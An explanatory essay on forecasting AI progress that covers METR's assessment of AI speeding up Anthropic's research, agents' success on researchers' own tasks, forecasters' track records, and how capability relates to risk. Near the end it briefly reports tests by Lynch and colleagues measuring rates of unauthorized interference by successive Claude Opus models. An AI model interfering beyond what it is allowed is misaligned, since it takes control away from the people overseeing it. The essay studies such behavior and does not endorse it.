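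### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

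The main published evidence is an index that combines many tests of ability. Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. This could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its competitors do.

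Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Even the data METR saw often had several plausible interpretations.

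News coverage also stated the finding more broadly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the article's summary omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction matters because models do worse at tasks that need judgment.

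If AI really has doubled the pace, it must be helping the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.) Progress comes from growth in computing power, at a rate $c$, and from better methods, at a rate $a$. Doubling the total without any extra computing power requires the methods to improve at a rate $a'$ such that

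$$c + a' = 2(c + a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{a'}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}.$$

If the two sources of progress used to contribute equally, methods now have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labor matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labor, so tripling that progress takes nine times as much labor. Cotra allows for the easiest ideas running out and estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

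The case for compounding needs more than a doubled pace, because AI's contribution must grow faster than new ideas become harder to find. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is weaker than evidence that no bottleneck exists, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several possible ones, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs.)

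In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

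These accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. We would expect a steady pace if AI's help is only making up for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic may also be ahead in using AI for research. But the companies use different indexes and publish different data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the contrast is real. The two accounts would lead a forecaster to very different rows of the table.

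### Success on researchers' own tasks

OpenAI says its agents complete 46% of the everyday tasks that its researchers delegate and that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). By METR's measure, similar models have about an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person a week.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the famous trend lines badly overstate what AI can do. Extrapolating METR's trend to September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 177 times that inside Google, which puts those horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

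The comparison has weaknesses. The 26.7 hours is estimated from another index of ability, not measured directly. Researchers may also delegate some tasks that nobody could complete, whereas METR's tasks have known solutions. But the difference is so large that these problems probably don't account for all of it. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work.

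How many years the gap represents depends on how fast the horizons grow. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, everyday research would be only about two years behind. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that from June to October. Four months is a short period for estimating a trend, but a few more reports like these should show which growth rate is right.

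### How forecasters have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants, including experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. When the institute scored the short-term questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four questions about AI's test scores and its performance in mathematics, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%.

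The same rapid progress caused all four failures, so they aren't independent. But they show that skill at forecasting elections and wars doesn't automatically carry over to AI.

People who follow AI closely have also guessed too low. In January 2026, when the longest measured 50% time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours by early March, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the time horizon was about a work week, near the top of Cotra's range. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

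The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, erred in the other direction at first. It implied that models would score 85% on a well-known programming test by late summer. In August, a commenter on tdo's post noted that the best score was about 75%. Its writers graded their 2025 predictions early in 2026 and found that measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

More recent assessments of the scenario disagree. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of it. Naam calculates that the scenario's time horizons are more than 100 times as long as those for actual work at OpenAI and Google. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz is describing the speed of research at one company and Naam the length of everyday tasks, and a scenario that combines many quantities can be too slow on one and too fast on another.

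A mistake about a trend is usually a mistake about timing. If progress runs at 65% of the predicted pace, what the forecaster expected in two years takes about three. But a particular event that a forecaster predicts may never happen. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading American company's best model in February 2027. A theft could fail to occur even if capabilities advanced exactly as predicted, or occur even if they were far behind.

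Someone can also be right about a trend but wrong about an event. In August 2025, another commenter on tdo's post took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against *AI 2027*'s projection of four hours for the end of the year. The commenter also guessed that GPT-5 would be the biggest release of 2025. The commenter was right to doubt the projection, but by the end of the year Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon about twice as long as GPT-5's.

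A forecast about an event is easier to get right if the forecaster can help to bring it about. In 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the goal on time. OpenAI chose the date, built the system and decided what counted as an intern. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents still fail at over half of the delegated tasks that take two to four hours, so OpenAI could have missed the goal under a different definition.

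### From capability to behavior

A forecast of a time horizon, even a perfect one, covers only what an AI will be able to do. The chance that a system causes a particular disaster is the chance that it is able to, multiplied by the chance that it does so if it is able to. Suppose capability trends raise the chance that it is able to from 10% to 90%. The risk then rises from 5% to 45% if a system with that ability would cause the disaster 50% of the time, but only from 0.01% to 0.09% if it would do so 0.1% of the time.

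Behavior hasn't followed the trend in capability so far. In the tests by Lynch and colleagues, each version of Claude Opus was more capable than the last, but their rates of unauthorized interference showed no steady trend. The rates presumably changed because of how developers trained each version, which a chart of time horizons doesn't show.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. The institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how high they put the long-term risks. The experts forecast AI's test scores somewhat more accurately than the superforecasters did, but this is little reason to prefer their estimate of extinction risk, because extinction also depends on what goals AIs will have and how people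 will respond.

Capability still matters for behavior. A system can't carry out a plan beyond its ability, so a reliable trend can rule out some dangers for a while. Longer tasks also give a system more opportunities to go wrong. If it has a 0.1% chance of doing something seriously harmful in each hour of human work it takes over, the chance is about 0.02% for a 12-minute task and about 4% for a 40-hour one. To keep the risk per task constant, developers would have to reduce the hourly rate as fast as the tasks get longer.

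Evaluators judge capability and risk separately. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.
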